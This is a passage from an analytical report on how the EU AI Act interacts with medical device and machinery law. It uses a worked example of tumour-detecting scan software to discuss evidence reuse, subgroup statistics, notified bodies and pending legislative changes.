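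The second question is what "overall" means. The second condition is better read as dealing with duties that depend on each other. For example, Article 8(1) requires providers to take the risk management system into account when they meet the other requirements. If the Commission limited risk management because device law has a similar process, it might also weaken the choice of accuracy thresholds, which is made through risk management. "Overall" could also be read to let the Commission offset weaker bias checks with stronger clinical testing under device law. The first condition makes that reading difficult because it compares protection one duty at a time, and the preamble requires that the level of protection "is not reduced", without the word "overall".

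One way to test whether device law and the AI rules are equivalent would be to give assessors several realistic product files with known defects, such as scan-reading software trained on almost no patients under 40. One group would apply device law alone, and another would apply both laws. If the first group found the defects as often as the second, the Commission would have good evidence of equivalence. This would be a more direct check than comparing the wording of the laws, which cannot show how many defects assessors would find under each. Article 2(13) does not require such a trial, and the Commission could rely on a legal comparison alone.

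A poor decision would also affect competition. *AI in Medicine* (2026), a commentary from the Petrie-Flom health law centre at Harvard, discusses the plan to stop applying the AI Act's requirements to medical devices. It warns that companies that have invested in reducing bias and explaining their systems' outputs may have to compete with products built for minimal compliance. A broad delegated act could have the same effect on a smaller scale, and manufacturers that prepared early would lose the most.

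Wide use of the power would probably meet resistance. In a July 2026 joint letter published by the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026), organisations of doctors, pharmacists, hospitals and consumers called the Commission's plan for medical devices "an unacceptable rollback". They could ask Parliament to object to a delegated act on the same grounds.

### When a test supports a second requirement

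A manufacturer does not need a special clause to use one test result twice. It can cite the hospital study under both laws if the study really answers both questions. That requires a match on four points:

- The version tested must be the version for sale. If the manufacturer retrains the model after the study, or changes how suspicious an area must look before the software marks it, the old result describes a different product.
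- The test must measure the property that the second requirement concerns. Sensitivity, the share of actual tumours that the software finds, says little about false alarms. It also gives no information about whether radiologists notice the software's mistakes.
- The patients and conditions must match those that the second requirement covers. Scans from six university hospitals with new equipment may not represent a small clinic with an old scanner.
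- The result must satisfy the second requirement's acceptance limit, which is the worst result that still counts as a pass.

The limits can differ, because a result that passes a strict limit also passes a looser one. If a manufacturer requires at least 90 per cent sensitivity to comply with device law and at least 85 per cent for the same claim in its AI Act file, a result that meets the first limit also meets the second. But a good result for all patients together does not imply a good result for each group of patients, even if the limit is strict.

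The AI Act requires the limit to be set before the test, which can also disqualify a study designed for device law, such as one meant only to show that the software performs no worse than an older product.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. The manufacturer tests the scan reader on 200 patients with tumours, and the software finds the tumour in 184 of them. Its sensitivity is 184 ÷ 200, or 92 per cent.

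Another 200 patients would give a slightly different result, so the manufacturer also calculates a range of plausible values for the true sensitivity. It uses the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. If *p* is the share of tumours found, *n* the number of patients and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

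With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 200, this gives a range from 87.4 to 95.0 per cent. The manufacturer had decided before the study that the lower end must exceed 85 per cent. The software passes, and if the four points match, the result supports the general accuracy claim under both laws.

The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to look for bias. Of the 200 patients, 20 were under 40, and the software found the tumour in 16 of them, or 80 per cent, with an interval from 58.4 to 91.9 per cent. The lower end is below 85 per cent, so the study fails the same rule for patients under 40.

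This failure does not prove that the software works worse for them, because the interval includes values above 85 per cent and four missed tumours could partly be bad luck. But the manufacturer lacks the evidence to claim adequate performance in this group, and the 92 per cent average does not provide it.

No result from 20 patients could have passed, because even if the software had found all 20 tumours, the lower end of the interval would have been 83.9 per cent, below the required 85 per cent. The manufacturer would need at least 22 younger patients even with a perfect result. If the software found 92 per cent of their tumours, it would need about 100, and the lower end would only just exceed 85 per cent. The manufacturer could have calculated this before collecting any scans. A company that plans to use a study under both laws should therefore set the size of each subgroup at the start,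 when adding patients is still fairly cheap.

The general result also depends on the mix of patients. Among the 180 patients aged 40 or over, the software found 168 tumours, or 93.3 per cent. If the rates in both age groups held at a hospital where 30 per cent of the patients with tumours were under 40, the software would find about 89 per cent of tumours overall, compared with 92 per cent in the study.

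The study would support only some of the claims in the manufacturer's merged file:

| Claim in the file | Does the study support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds more than 85 per cent of tumours in patients like those in the study | Yes | The lower end of the interval is 87.4 per cent |
| It finds more than 85 per cent in patients under 40 | No | The lower end is 58.4 per cent, from only 20 patients |
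| Radiologists notice when the software misses a tumour | No | The study tested the software without radiologists |
| The software finds tumours in scans that someone has altered to hide them | No | Nobody had altered the scans |
| The retrained version performs as well | No | The study tested the earlier version |

The manufacturer has yet to do the work needed to support four of the five claims, but a reader might think the file is thorough because it cites the same study beside all five.

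### The cost of sharing a test

Using one test for several requirements saves money, but a hidden flaw in that test would weaken the evidence for all of them. Suppose the radiologists who labelled the scans overlooked the same faint tumours that the software overlooks. The test would not count those tumours as misses, so it would overstate the software's accuracy.

If each test has a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw and a manufacturer runs five independent tests, one for each of five requirements, the chance that all five tests are sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The chance that at least one requirement has false support is therefore about 23 per cent. If a single test supports all five requirements, that chance is 5 per cent.

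Sharing a test makes errors less frequent, but a flaw in the shared test removes the support for all five requirements at once. The chance of all five losing their support is 1 in 20 with a shared test, compared with about 3 in 10 million (0.05⁵) with independent tests. The expected number of requirements with false support is 0.25 in either case (5 × 0.05).

An error in shared test data matters more when the requirements are meant to protect against each other's failures. The accuracy requirement should keep missed tumours rare, human oversight should let a radiologist catch some of those that remain, and the instructions should warn about the scans on which the software does badly. If the manufacturer designs the oversight and the warnings from the same mislabelled scans, neither will deal with the faint tumours, and the radiologist will trust the software on the scans where it misses them.

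Five tests by one manufacturer are rarely fully independent either. If they use the same radiologists or the same six hospitals, one mistake can affect several of them, so the true risk is between the two calculations. Separate tests give little protection if they all rely on the same labels.

The manufacturer could instead spend part of what it saves on a second test of the main claim. This test could use new scans from other hospitals, with tumours confirmed by biopsy so that the labels no longer depend on a radiologist's reading. If each test had an independent 5 per cent chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only once in 400 cases. The manufacturer would pay for two tests rather than five. The second test helps only if the manufacturer investigates when the results disagree, rather than submitting the better one.

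### Mapping requirements across laws

A company that uses the same evidence several times has to keep track of where it used it. If it discovers that the labels in its test data were wrong, it must find every claim that depended on them. Many compliance teams do this with a map, a table that links each legal requirement to the company's internal controls. A control is a standing measure, such as a rule that a named doctor must approve every new version of the software.

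*EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) provides such a map between the AI Act and Saxton's own AI Adoption Controls Framework. It divides the Act into 31 items. The framework's controls meet 17 of them directly and 13 partly, and Saxton deliberately left one out of scope. A company that already used these controls would therefore still need further work on the 13 partly met items.

These numbers are a weak measure of real overlap. Saxton drafted the map with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it himself the next day, rating his confidence as high for 26 items and medium for five. No second assessor repeated his judgements independently, so we can't tell how often another expert would have called a direct match partial. He also compared legal duties with descriptions of controls, and a well-described control can still work badly in a real company.

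A map of requirements can quickly become outdated. Saxton describes Article 4 as a duty to make sure that staff are sufficiently literate in AI, which was close to the original text. Since July 2026, companies have only had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any specific level. A company relying on the November map would do more than the law requires, which is harmless here. But if an amendment made a duty stricter, a company relying on an outdated map would not fully meet it.

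A map also leaves out the four points that determine whether evidence can be reused. Its cells for accuracy and bias could both say "met" and refer to the same study of 200 patients. Safety engineers have a fuller format called an assurance case, a written argument that links each claim to its evidence and states the assumptions connecting them. For the scan reader, the assurance case would cite the study as evidence of general accuracy and state that the claim holds for version 2.1, for patients like those in the six hospitals, and for unaltered scans.

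To use the study for a second claim, the manufacturer can compare those assumptions with what the new claim requires. The claim about patients under 40 would fail at this step, because the study included only 20 of them. If the manufacturer releases version 2.2, it can also use the format to find every claim that depends on version 2.1 and decide which tests to repeat.

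## Medical devices: one assessment under two regulations

The maker of the scan reader submits all its claims to one notified body in one procedure. Device law sets the steps of that procedure, and the AI Act adds requirements to them. Device law here means the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which covers the scan reader, and its In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood.

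The main official guide to the combined procedure is *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a list of 36 questions and answers that appeared on the European Commission's website on 19 June 2025. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, both made up of national representatives, endorsed it. The guide is not binding and does not represent the Commission's official position.

The Digital Omnibus has made this FAQ out of date in two places. The FAQ gives August 2027 as the start date for AI in products, which is now August 2028. It also counts each unit of a device separately, but later units of a model already on sale are now exempt as long as the design stays the same.

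The FAQ's basic position, that both laws apply at once, still stands. The groups' reason is that device law covers the risks of medical software but does not "explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". One of the two groups includes national device authorities, so their view counts against the industry's argument that device law already protects patients equally well.

### Device class and high-risk status

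The manufacturer first describes the scan reader's intended purpose, which is to mark possible tumours for a radiologist, and derives the device class from it. Diagnostic software is usually in Class IIa or higher, depending on how badly a wrong result could harm the patient. Missing a tumour can seriously harm the patient, so Class IIb is plausible. Either class makes the scan reader high-risk under the AI Act.

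The FAQ contains a table, which its authors call non-exhaustive, of the device classes that meet the conditions in Article 6(1):

| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR Class I, except the kinds in the next row | No | No |
| MDR Class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Class IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI, products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic contact lenses | Yes, except non-invasive products in Class I | Yes, with the same exception |
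| IVDR Class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR Class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR Class B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a health institution makes and uses itself | No | No |

The link runs in one direction only: high-risk status under the AI Act does not move the device into a higher class.

One odd result in the table concerns sterile Class I devices, for which the notified body checks only how the manufacturer achieves and maintains sterility. If two Class I devices contained the same AI, only the one sold sterile would be high-risk, even though sterility has nothing to do with the software.

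The last row matters more for patients. A hospital can build its own scan reader without a notified body if it uses the software only within its own institution and meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR. The hospital's developers might train the software on scans from very few patients under 40, and Article 10 of the AI Act would not require them to look for the resulting bias.

Hospitals may merit lighter treatment because they know their own scanners and patients, and their radiologists can report errors directly to the developers. But one hospital has fewer test patients than a manufacturer that collects scans from six hospitals. The two groups recognise that in-house AI carries risks of its own and have promised further guidance.

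### From quality system to declaration

The manufacturer already has a quality management system under device law. The AI Act requires such a system to cover at least thirteen aspects, and the FAQ encourages manufacturers to add any missing ones to their existing system. The maker of the scan reader might add a procedure for accepting new scans into the training set, with a named person who checks where they came from, and another for storing the software's logs. Device law already lets authorities trace a device from factory to hospital, but the AI Act's logs record what the software does in use.

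The single technical file grows in a similar way. Device law already requires it to describe the software, its architecture, how it processes data and how the manufacturer controls risks. For the AI Act, the manufacturer adds its main design choices, the origin and preparation of its data, the test results for the AI, and the computing resources it used for development and training. Since July 2026, small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may use a simplified form for the AI Act's part. The Commission must design the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

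The notified body then audits the quality system, reviews the technical file and inspects the company. Article 43(3) also brings in parts of Annex VII of the AI Act, which give the notified body considerable powers over an AI system:

- It can examine the training, validation and testing data where it needs to, including by remote access.
- It can demand more evidence or further tests, and run tests itself if the manufacturer's do not satisfy it.
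- It can examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.
- If the training data do not meet the requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the model before applying again.

The notified body uses these powers only on the files it opens, and it does not open every file before issuing a certificate. For Class IIa, it must review at least one representative device in each category. For Class IIb, it must review one in each generic device group, a narrower set of similar devices. According to MDCG 2025-6, the same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI.

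Suppose a manufacturer sells five Class IIa scan readers, for the lung, breast, liver, kidney and brain, and all five belong to one category. The notified body could review only the lung file before issuing the first certificate and sample the others in later years. Sampling works well for things that similar devices share, such as the software release procedure, but less well for training data, because each product has its own. Finding that the lung data set is good doesn't show whether the breast data set left out younger women.

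If the assessment succeeds, the notified body issues its certificate and the manufacturer signs the single declaration, which must identify the AI system clearly enough for authorities to trace it.

### How much of the device evidence carries over

The FAQ pairs many duties in the two laws but doesn't state how much evidence a manufacturer can reuse. The verdicts below are judgements about what each duty requires the manufacturer to measure or document. "Same evidence" means a good device file should normally be enough.

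| AI Act duty | Closest duty in device law | Verdict | What the scan reader's maker still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risks to health and safety | Risk management over the device's whole life | Same evidence | Little, if the risk file covers wrong outputs |
| Article 9, risks to fundamental rights | No explicit equivalent | New work | Assess whether the software could disadvantage some groups of patients |
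| Article 10, testing data | Clinical data that represent the intended patients | Partly the same | Include enough patients from each relevant group |
| Article 10, training data | Records of software design and verification | New work | Document the origin and labelling of the training scans and examine them for bias |
| Article 13, information for deployers | Instructions on purpose, performance and limits | Partly the same | Explain to the hospital how to interpret the marks and when accuracy drops |
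| Article 14, human oversight | Safe design and usability engineering | Partly the same | Test whether radiologists notice the software's mistakes |
| Article 15, accuracy | Clinical evaluation | Partly the same | Report the chosen accuracy measures and compare them with limits set in advance |
| Article 15, robustness | Reliable performance in the intended use | Partly the same | Try poor images and unfamiliar scanners |
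| Article 15, cybersecurity | Protection against unauthorised access | Partly the same | Protect the model and training data against attacks specific to AI |

The FAQ is hard to interpret on Article 10. Device law requires robust clinical data from well-designed studies, which concerns the data used to evaluate the finished device. The FAQ also recommends that training, validation and testing data all include enough patients of different ages, sexes, ethnicities, locations and medical conditions, but does not make clear which law this follows from. If it follows from device law, the study with only 20 patients under 40 may be too weak to satisfy either law, and the industry's case for equivalence is stronger than the table suggests.

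The two laws also require instructions for different readers. Under device law, the "user" is a health professional or lay person who uses the device, which for the scan-reading software is the radiologist. Under the AI Act, the "deployer" is the organisation or person under whose authority the system operates, which here is the hospital. The radiologist needs to know what a mark on the scan means. The hospital also needs to know which of its scanners the manufacturer tested the software with, because it decides where to install it. A patient who uses an AI device privately at home is a user but not a deployer, so Article 13 does not require the manufacturer to write for that patient.

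Human oversight fits into device law's fixed order for handling risk. The manufacturer first removes as much risk as possible through design, then adds protection such as alarms, and finally warns about the risk that remains. A stop button can be one of these measures.

But more human control is not always safer. The FAQ gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical device, where a person who intervenes at a critical moment could endanger the patient. The manufacturer should prevent intervention at that point and justify this in its risk assessment. With the scan reader, the radiologist can easily overrule a mark, and the main danger is that they stop examining the scans themselves. A standard usability test, which checks whether people can operate the device without errors, would reveal this only if it included scans that the software got wrong.

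For many digital products, meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the scan reader's maker has to show that the product's cybersecurity meets both device law and Article 15 of the AI Act.

### Why clinical evaluation and accuracy differ

In a clinical evaluation under device law, the manufacturer shows that the device is safe, performs as intended and, where applicable, benefits patients. The AI Act does not use the term "clinical evaluation", and its Article 15 concerns the accuracy of the system itself. Comparing the software's marks with confirmed tumours can provide evidence for both the clinical evaluation and Article 15, but it does not show whether radiologists find more tumours with the software than without it.

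An accurate product may bring no benefit. Software that finds 92 per cent of tumours adds nothing if radiologists already find those same tumours. A less accurate product could be useful if it finds mainly tumours that radiologists overlook.

The following example uses invented figures. It extends the earlier test on 200 patients with tumours, in which the software detected tumours in 184 patients and missed them in 16. Radiologists now read the same scans twice, some months apart, first alone and then with the software.

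| | The 184 tumours the software marks | The 16 tumours it misses | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone find | 170 | 10 | 180 (90%) |
| Radiologists with the software find | 180 | 6 | 186 (93%) |

The software's own accuracy, which Article 15 covers, is still 92 per cent. The clinical evaluation can report a benefit, since radiologists find six more tumours with the software than without it. But when they use the software, they find only six of the 16 tumours it misses, compared with ten when they read alone. They seem to trust an unmarked scan too much, a tendency that Article 14 addresses.

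The rise from 90 to 93 per cent does not show the four tumours that radiologists found without the software but missed with it. The manufacturer could present that rise as proof of both benefit and good oversight, but to satisfy Article 14 as well, it has to report the third column separately.

With only sixteen tumours, the difference between ten and six could be chance. The manufacturer could add more scans that it knows the software gets wrong, which would be cheaper than recruiting enough new patients to produce the same number of misses. But it could not use the enlarged set to calculate overall accuracy, because difficult scans would be far more common in it than in a hospital. It would have to plan two separate analyses.

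The manufacturer may also want to try the software on real patients before selling it. The FAQ treats a clinical investigation under device law as real-world testing under the AI Act. When the two groups wrote the FAQ, the Act's article on such testing covered only uses in Annex III. In July 2026, the European Union extended the article to products under Section A, without changing device law's own rules on clinical investigations. The article requires a real-world testing plan, and manufacturers do not yet know how far their clinical investigation plan can meet that requirement.

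### Who may check the AI

Normally, only bodies that a member state has designated under the AI Act may assess compliance with it, because a notified body that can assess hip implants may have nobody who can judge a training set. Article 43(3) makes an exception for notified bodies already designated under device law. They may assess the AI requirements if the device authorities have verified that they are independent and impartial, employ enough people who know AI and data, and take part in coordination with other notified bodies.

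The authorities must have verified this as part of the body's existing notification. Some bodies were designated for medical devices before the AI Act existed, so their assessors cannot have checked them against the Act's criteria. It is unclear whether an older finding that a body has good software experts is enough. If authorities accept such findings too readily, a body could certify the scan reader's training data without anyone having examined whether the body's staff understand such data.

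Bodies that use the exception must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The article does not state whether a body that has applied by then may keep using the exception while it waits for a decision. According to the preamble, the power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which suggests that it ends in January 2028 even if the authority has not decided. A body with a pending application might then be unable to help manufacturers during the last six months or so before the requirements apply to their products. However, the body could argue that it may continue, because the article sets only a deadline for applying.

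The Digital Omnibus is also meant to make designation faster. Where the sectoral law provides for it, a body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both laws. It can reuse documents and certificates from its device designation, and it needs only one AI Act designation even if it works under several Section A laws.

A designation covers only certain types of AI, which authorities describe with codes from the new Annex XIV. Codes beginning with AIP identify the product law, and those beginning with AIH identify the technology. Codes beginning with AIB cover biometric systems, such as remote identification of people, and do not apply to the scan reader.

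| Version of the scan reader | Product code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Marks tumours using a model trained only for images | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, image and video |
| Also drafts a written report with generative AI | AIP 0111 | AIH 0204 and AIH 0301, generative AI |
| Also orders follow-up scans as an AI agent | AIP 0111 | Those above and probably AIH 0401, emerging AI including agents |

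The manufacturer should check its notified body's codes before adding a feature. A body with only the image code could not assess automatic report drafting, even if the manufacturer considers it a minor addition. Because one body carries out the combined assessment, the manufacturer would probably have to move the whole device to another body.

The codes remain broad. AIH 0204 covers every image system other than generative and general-purpose AI, from a tumour detector to software that measures wounds in photographs. A body with this code has shown competence in image systems in general, but its staff may never have checked a medical data set for missing patient groups. A manufacturer that wants a thorough review has to ask about this separately.

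The rules on access to data may also make it hard for a notified body to check for bias. Under the new Article 4a, a manufacturer may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, if it has no other effective way and meets strict conditions. It may not let other parties access the data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. But a notified body is another party and may want to repeat the analysis. The manufacturer would be safer agreeing with the notified body in advance on a summary of results for each group, or letting it watch the analysis without receiving the data.

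Alexey Shiryaev of DNV, a notified body based in Norway, told the trade publication Medical Device Network that notified bodies' capacity was "already stretched" under device law and that AI standards were still emerging. He expected that building AI expertise now would improve later assessments. DNV sells such assessments, so it has an interest in presenting the extra AI work as worthwhile.

Stephen Gilbert, professor of medical device regulatory science at the Dresden University of Technology, attributed the delay under the AI Act more to the slow process of designating notified bodies than to a lack of willing or capable ones. If he is right, the single application should help more than hiring would.

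Christian Espinosa, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy for device makers, doubted that notified bodies in general are ready to evaluate AI. He described one that has decided to handle only software and AI devices, and he expects more to specialise. Specialists may understand the scan reader better, but if only a few bodies hold the image code, many manufacturers will compete for the same reviewers in the first half of 2028.

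### The proposal to move devices out of the AI Act

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed amending both device regulations. One part of the proposal would stop the AI Act's requirements from applying directly to medical devices and let the Commission write AI requirements into device law. Parliament later sought the same change in the Digital Omnibus for every product sector, but the member states' governments refused.

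MedTech Europe has wanted AI requirements placed inside device law from the start. It argues that specialised notified bodies already know these products and could check the AI under one set of rules. After governments prevailed in May 2026, it called the device revision "the critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns. Small companies have the most to gain from less paperwork, and small and medium-sized enterprises make up about 90 per cent of the medical technology industry, according to the proposal text that the Council of the EU published.

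Article 43(3) already provides for a single assessment, so the proposal is not needed for that. It could remove the second designation for notified bodies, which would ease the bottleneck that Gilbert described. But device law would then need its own test of whether a body understands AI. Without one, the shortage of designated bodies would end only because nobody was checking their AI skills.

MedTech Europe said the similar change that Parliament supported would leave safeguards on oversight, transparency, robustness, data and logging "intact". That is true only if equivalent rules exist in device law when the AI Act stops applying. Gilbert supports moving the requirements into device law but is unsure how, when or even whether all of them will be moved. He expects a "disorderly transition" and singles out human oversight as a requirement that should not be delayed.

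In its progress report of 5 June 2026, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, the Council of the EU refers to proposed powers to set AI requirements. A power alone does not oblige the Commission to act, whereas for machinery, legislators required it to act by a deadline. A similar duty for devices would address much of the criticism of the proposal, especially if the AI Act continued to apply until the new rules were in force.

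Health Action International objected that, under Parliament's version, AI devices would keep their high-risk label but would no longer have to meet meaningful high-risk obligations. It does not think copying the requirements into device law would close the gap. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, said in March that the AI Act should continue to apply as it stands. It pointed out that Article 8(2) already lets manufacturers combine their work and that official guidance exists, and argued that more guidance would therefore help the industry without another change in the law.

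Gilbert considers the practical difference between the laws fairly small, because a responsible company with a good quality system was probably doing most of what the AI Act requires before the Act existed. This complicates both sides' case, since moving the rules would save such a company little and patients would lose little. The move would mainly affect companies that do only what the law spells out. These companies would save the most, and an explicit duty to examine training data is most likely to change what reaches patients when it applies to their products.

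The proposal containing the AI clause also reduces checks in other ways. It would tie notified bodies' involvement more closely to risk, allow more flexible audits and let manufacturers use more kinds of evidence. According to the Council of the EU, several governments are cautious about the combined effect. Some also fear that lower fees for small manufacturers could threaten notified bodies' finances, which would worsen the capacity problem.

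The proposal would also change how device law classifies software (Al-Faruque, 2026), which could take some software out of the high-risk class.

The Commission published an estimate of cost savings with the proposal but no impact assessment, arguing that the main features of device law would stay the same. That argument is weak for the AI clause, which replaces one source of requirements with another that the Commission has not yet written. Legislators have no estimate of how many defects notified bodies would miss without the AI Act's specific duties.

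Governments disagree on the details. In June, several supported a single framework for AI devices, while some wanted to add to the powers the Commission had proposed. Health ministers then handed the proposal to the Irish presidency, as Paquiry reported in *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*.

Parliament has moved faster than the Council expected. In June it was aiming to vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. By then, the public health committee had adopted its position, which keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

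The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that the committee's position could create new risks for patients through exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. Some of its members are notified bodies, which earn money from such checks. Still, its warning suggests that the committee kept the change on AI in some form.

After the vote, Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The manufacturer of the scan reader may therefore have to design its studies in 2027 without knowing which law will contain the AI requirements in August 2028. Larger patient subgroups and a test of radiologists using the software would be useful either way, because they also strengthen the clinical evaluation. The manufacturer has more reason to postpone documents that only the AI Act requires, provided it keeps the records it would need to write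 them. It cannot easily reconstruct two years later who labelled a training scan or why the team excluded other scans.

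## Machinery: AI requirements moved into the machinery law

In July 2026, legislators took machines out of the AI Act's direct requirements and gave the Commission until August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into machinery law. The Commission proposes the same approach for medical devices.

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the machinery regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. The new regulation's preamble cites a 2020 Commission report that found gaps in how the old directive covered artificial intelligence and robotics, so it has some AI rules of its own. Machine builders may have to work with those rules alone for about eighteen months, until the requirements taken from the AI Act apply.

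### Which AI safety systems need a notified body

Most machine builders assess their own products. Annex I of the machinery regulation lists the exceptions, and for the categories in Part A the manufacturer must always involve a notified body. Two of the six points in Part A concern AI:

- Point 5 covers safety components that a company sells separately, if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to perform a safety function.
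- Point 6 covers machines with such a system built in. The notified body assesses only that system, and the manufacturer can assess the rest of the machine itself unless another point applies.

A builder that installs a component already certified under point 5 does not need a second certificate for it.

Part B includes devices that detect people (point 15) and logic units for safety functions (point 17), whether or not they use AI. Their manufacturers can avoid using a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements.

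The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. Some AI systems keep learning after sale, but far more often the developer freezes the trained model before shipping it. It is unclear whether points 5 and 6 cover a frozen model.

The wording favours a narrow reading, because Annex III refers to hazards that arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen model does not evolve. But the European Union's reasons in the preamble for requiring outside assessment favour a wide reading. They are these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data, and a frozen model can have all four. The preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is programmed only to carry out automated functions. A frozen neural network fits the first half of that description but hardly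 the second, because its behaviour comes from training data.

The answer also determines whether the requirements taken from the AI Act apply to the machine, because AI in a product is high-risk only if sectoral law requires an outside assessment. The UK government applies this rule to machinery in a memorandum attached to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Ireland government paper. The memorandum treats machines in both parts of Annex I as high-risk, even where the manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following standards, and machines outside Annex I as not high-risk.

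| System that detects people | Place in Annex I | High-risk AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning, built into a robot | Part A, point 6 | Yes |
| Frozen, built into a robot by its maker | Part A, point 6, on the wide reading; none on the narrow one | Depends on the reading |
| Frozen, sold separately as a protective device | At least Part B, point 15 | Yes |

On the narrow reading, a robot maker could avoid both the notified body and the new AI requirements by freezing its model and building the detection system itself, but a company selling the same software separately could not. Freezing improves safety by keeping the model in use the same as the one the maker tested, but it also preserves any flaws in that model, such as a failure to detect people in dark clothing.

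### Rules that apply from January 2027

Annex III contains the essential requirements for all machines, including those outside Annex I. Under section 1.2.1, a fault in the hardware or logic of the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Where appropriate to the risks, the system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

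Section 1.2.1 adds requirements for self-evolving control systems that work with some autonomy. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. Safety software must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year.

Section 1.1.9 requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. A neural network's trained parameters presumably count as critical data, so replacing them should leave a trace. It is less clear whether "corruption" includes an input designed to deceive the network.

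If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, and the data, development and testing behind it. From January 2027, the manufacturer may therefore have to describe its training data. It does not yet have to examine that data for bias, which Article 10 of the AI Act would require.

### How the transfer works

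In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union made the transfer in four steps:

1. It deleted machinery from Section A of Annex I to the AI Act and added the machinery regulation to Section B.
2. It added a paragraph to Article 8 of the machinery regulation, under which the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts that put AI requirements into Annex III.
3. It specified which parts of the AI Act those requirements must reflect. They are Chapter III, Section 2, which contains the requirements for the system itself, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.
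4. It added Article 20(10), which lets manufacturers rely on AI Act standards until machinery has AI standards of its own.

The Commission must ensure that the "relevant" requirements "are reflected" and that the level of protection is consistent with the AI Act. This is firmer than the amended wording for civil aviation, where the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, but it leaves room for changes. According to the UK government, the wording may allow further streamlining and adaptation to the sector. Adaptation could improve the rules by giving robot makers a maximum stopping distance, for example, which is more specific than the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy". It could also let the Commission drop a duty it considers irrelevant to machines.

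Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 fit awkwardly into Annex III, which concerns the design and construction of machines, because they impose duties on companies. An inspector can check a robot's brakes but can't tell from the robot whether its manufacturer reports accidents. If a manufacturer chooses type examination, the notified body examines the technical design and a specimen of the machine, but does not audit the quality system. Unless the Commission resolves this, a manufacturer could obtain its certificate without anyone outside the company checking that it meets the new quality management duties.

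Notified bodies that assess machines will also lack some of the powers that notified bodies have over medical AI, because the provisions on examining training data and retraining an inadequate model are not among those the Commission must reflect. They also do not need a designation under the AI Act. The Act's product codes for notified bodies start at AIP 0102, for the second law in Section A, because machinery was the first.

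The delegated acts had not appeared when EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, published *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* on 6 August 2026. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting one. After adoption, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend that period by two more. If the Commission adopted an act in early April 2028, the act could still apply on time after an extension, but machine builders would have had the final text for only four months.

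Machine builders may also have lost the exemption for models already on sale. That exemption, which could benefit the scan reader, applies only to the AI Act, and the new duties for machines will be in machinery law. Unless the Commission adds a transitional rule, every robot sold after the new requirements start to apply would have to meet them, even if the model had been on the market since 2027.

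### What Article 20(10) can give

Under Article 20(10), a high-risk AI system is presumed to meet the AI requirements in Annex III if it complies with the relevant AI Act standards or common specifications. This presumption has an effect only if both the requirements and the standards exist.

| What exists | Effect of Article 20(10) |
|---|---|
| Neither the new requirements nor the standards | None |
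| The standards only | No legal effect, but builders can already design to them |
| The new requirements only | None; the builder must argue its own case |
| Both | The presumption applies |
| Both, and AI standards for machinery | Article 20(10) ends and the regulation's ordinary presumption takes over |

Machinery was in the first row when the Digital Omnibus entered into force. The only published AI Act standard describes a quality management system, which Annex III does not yet require. The article's wording weighs against applying the presumption to the existing rules on self-evolving systems, because it refers to requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems", a term that Annex III does not use. A broader reading would also be unsafe, since a general standard on AI accuracy, for example, might not require testing whether a robot stays within its movement space.

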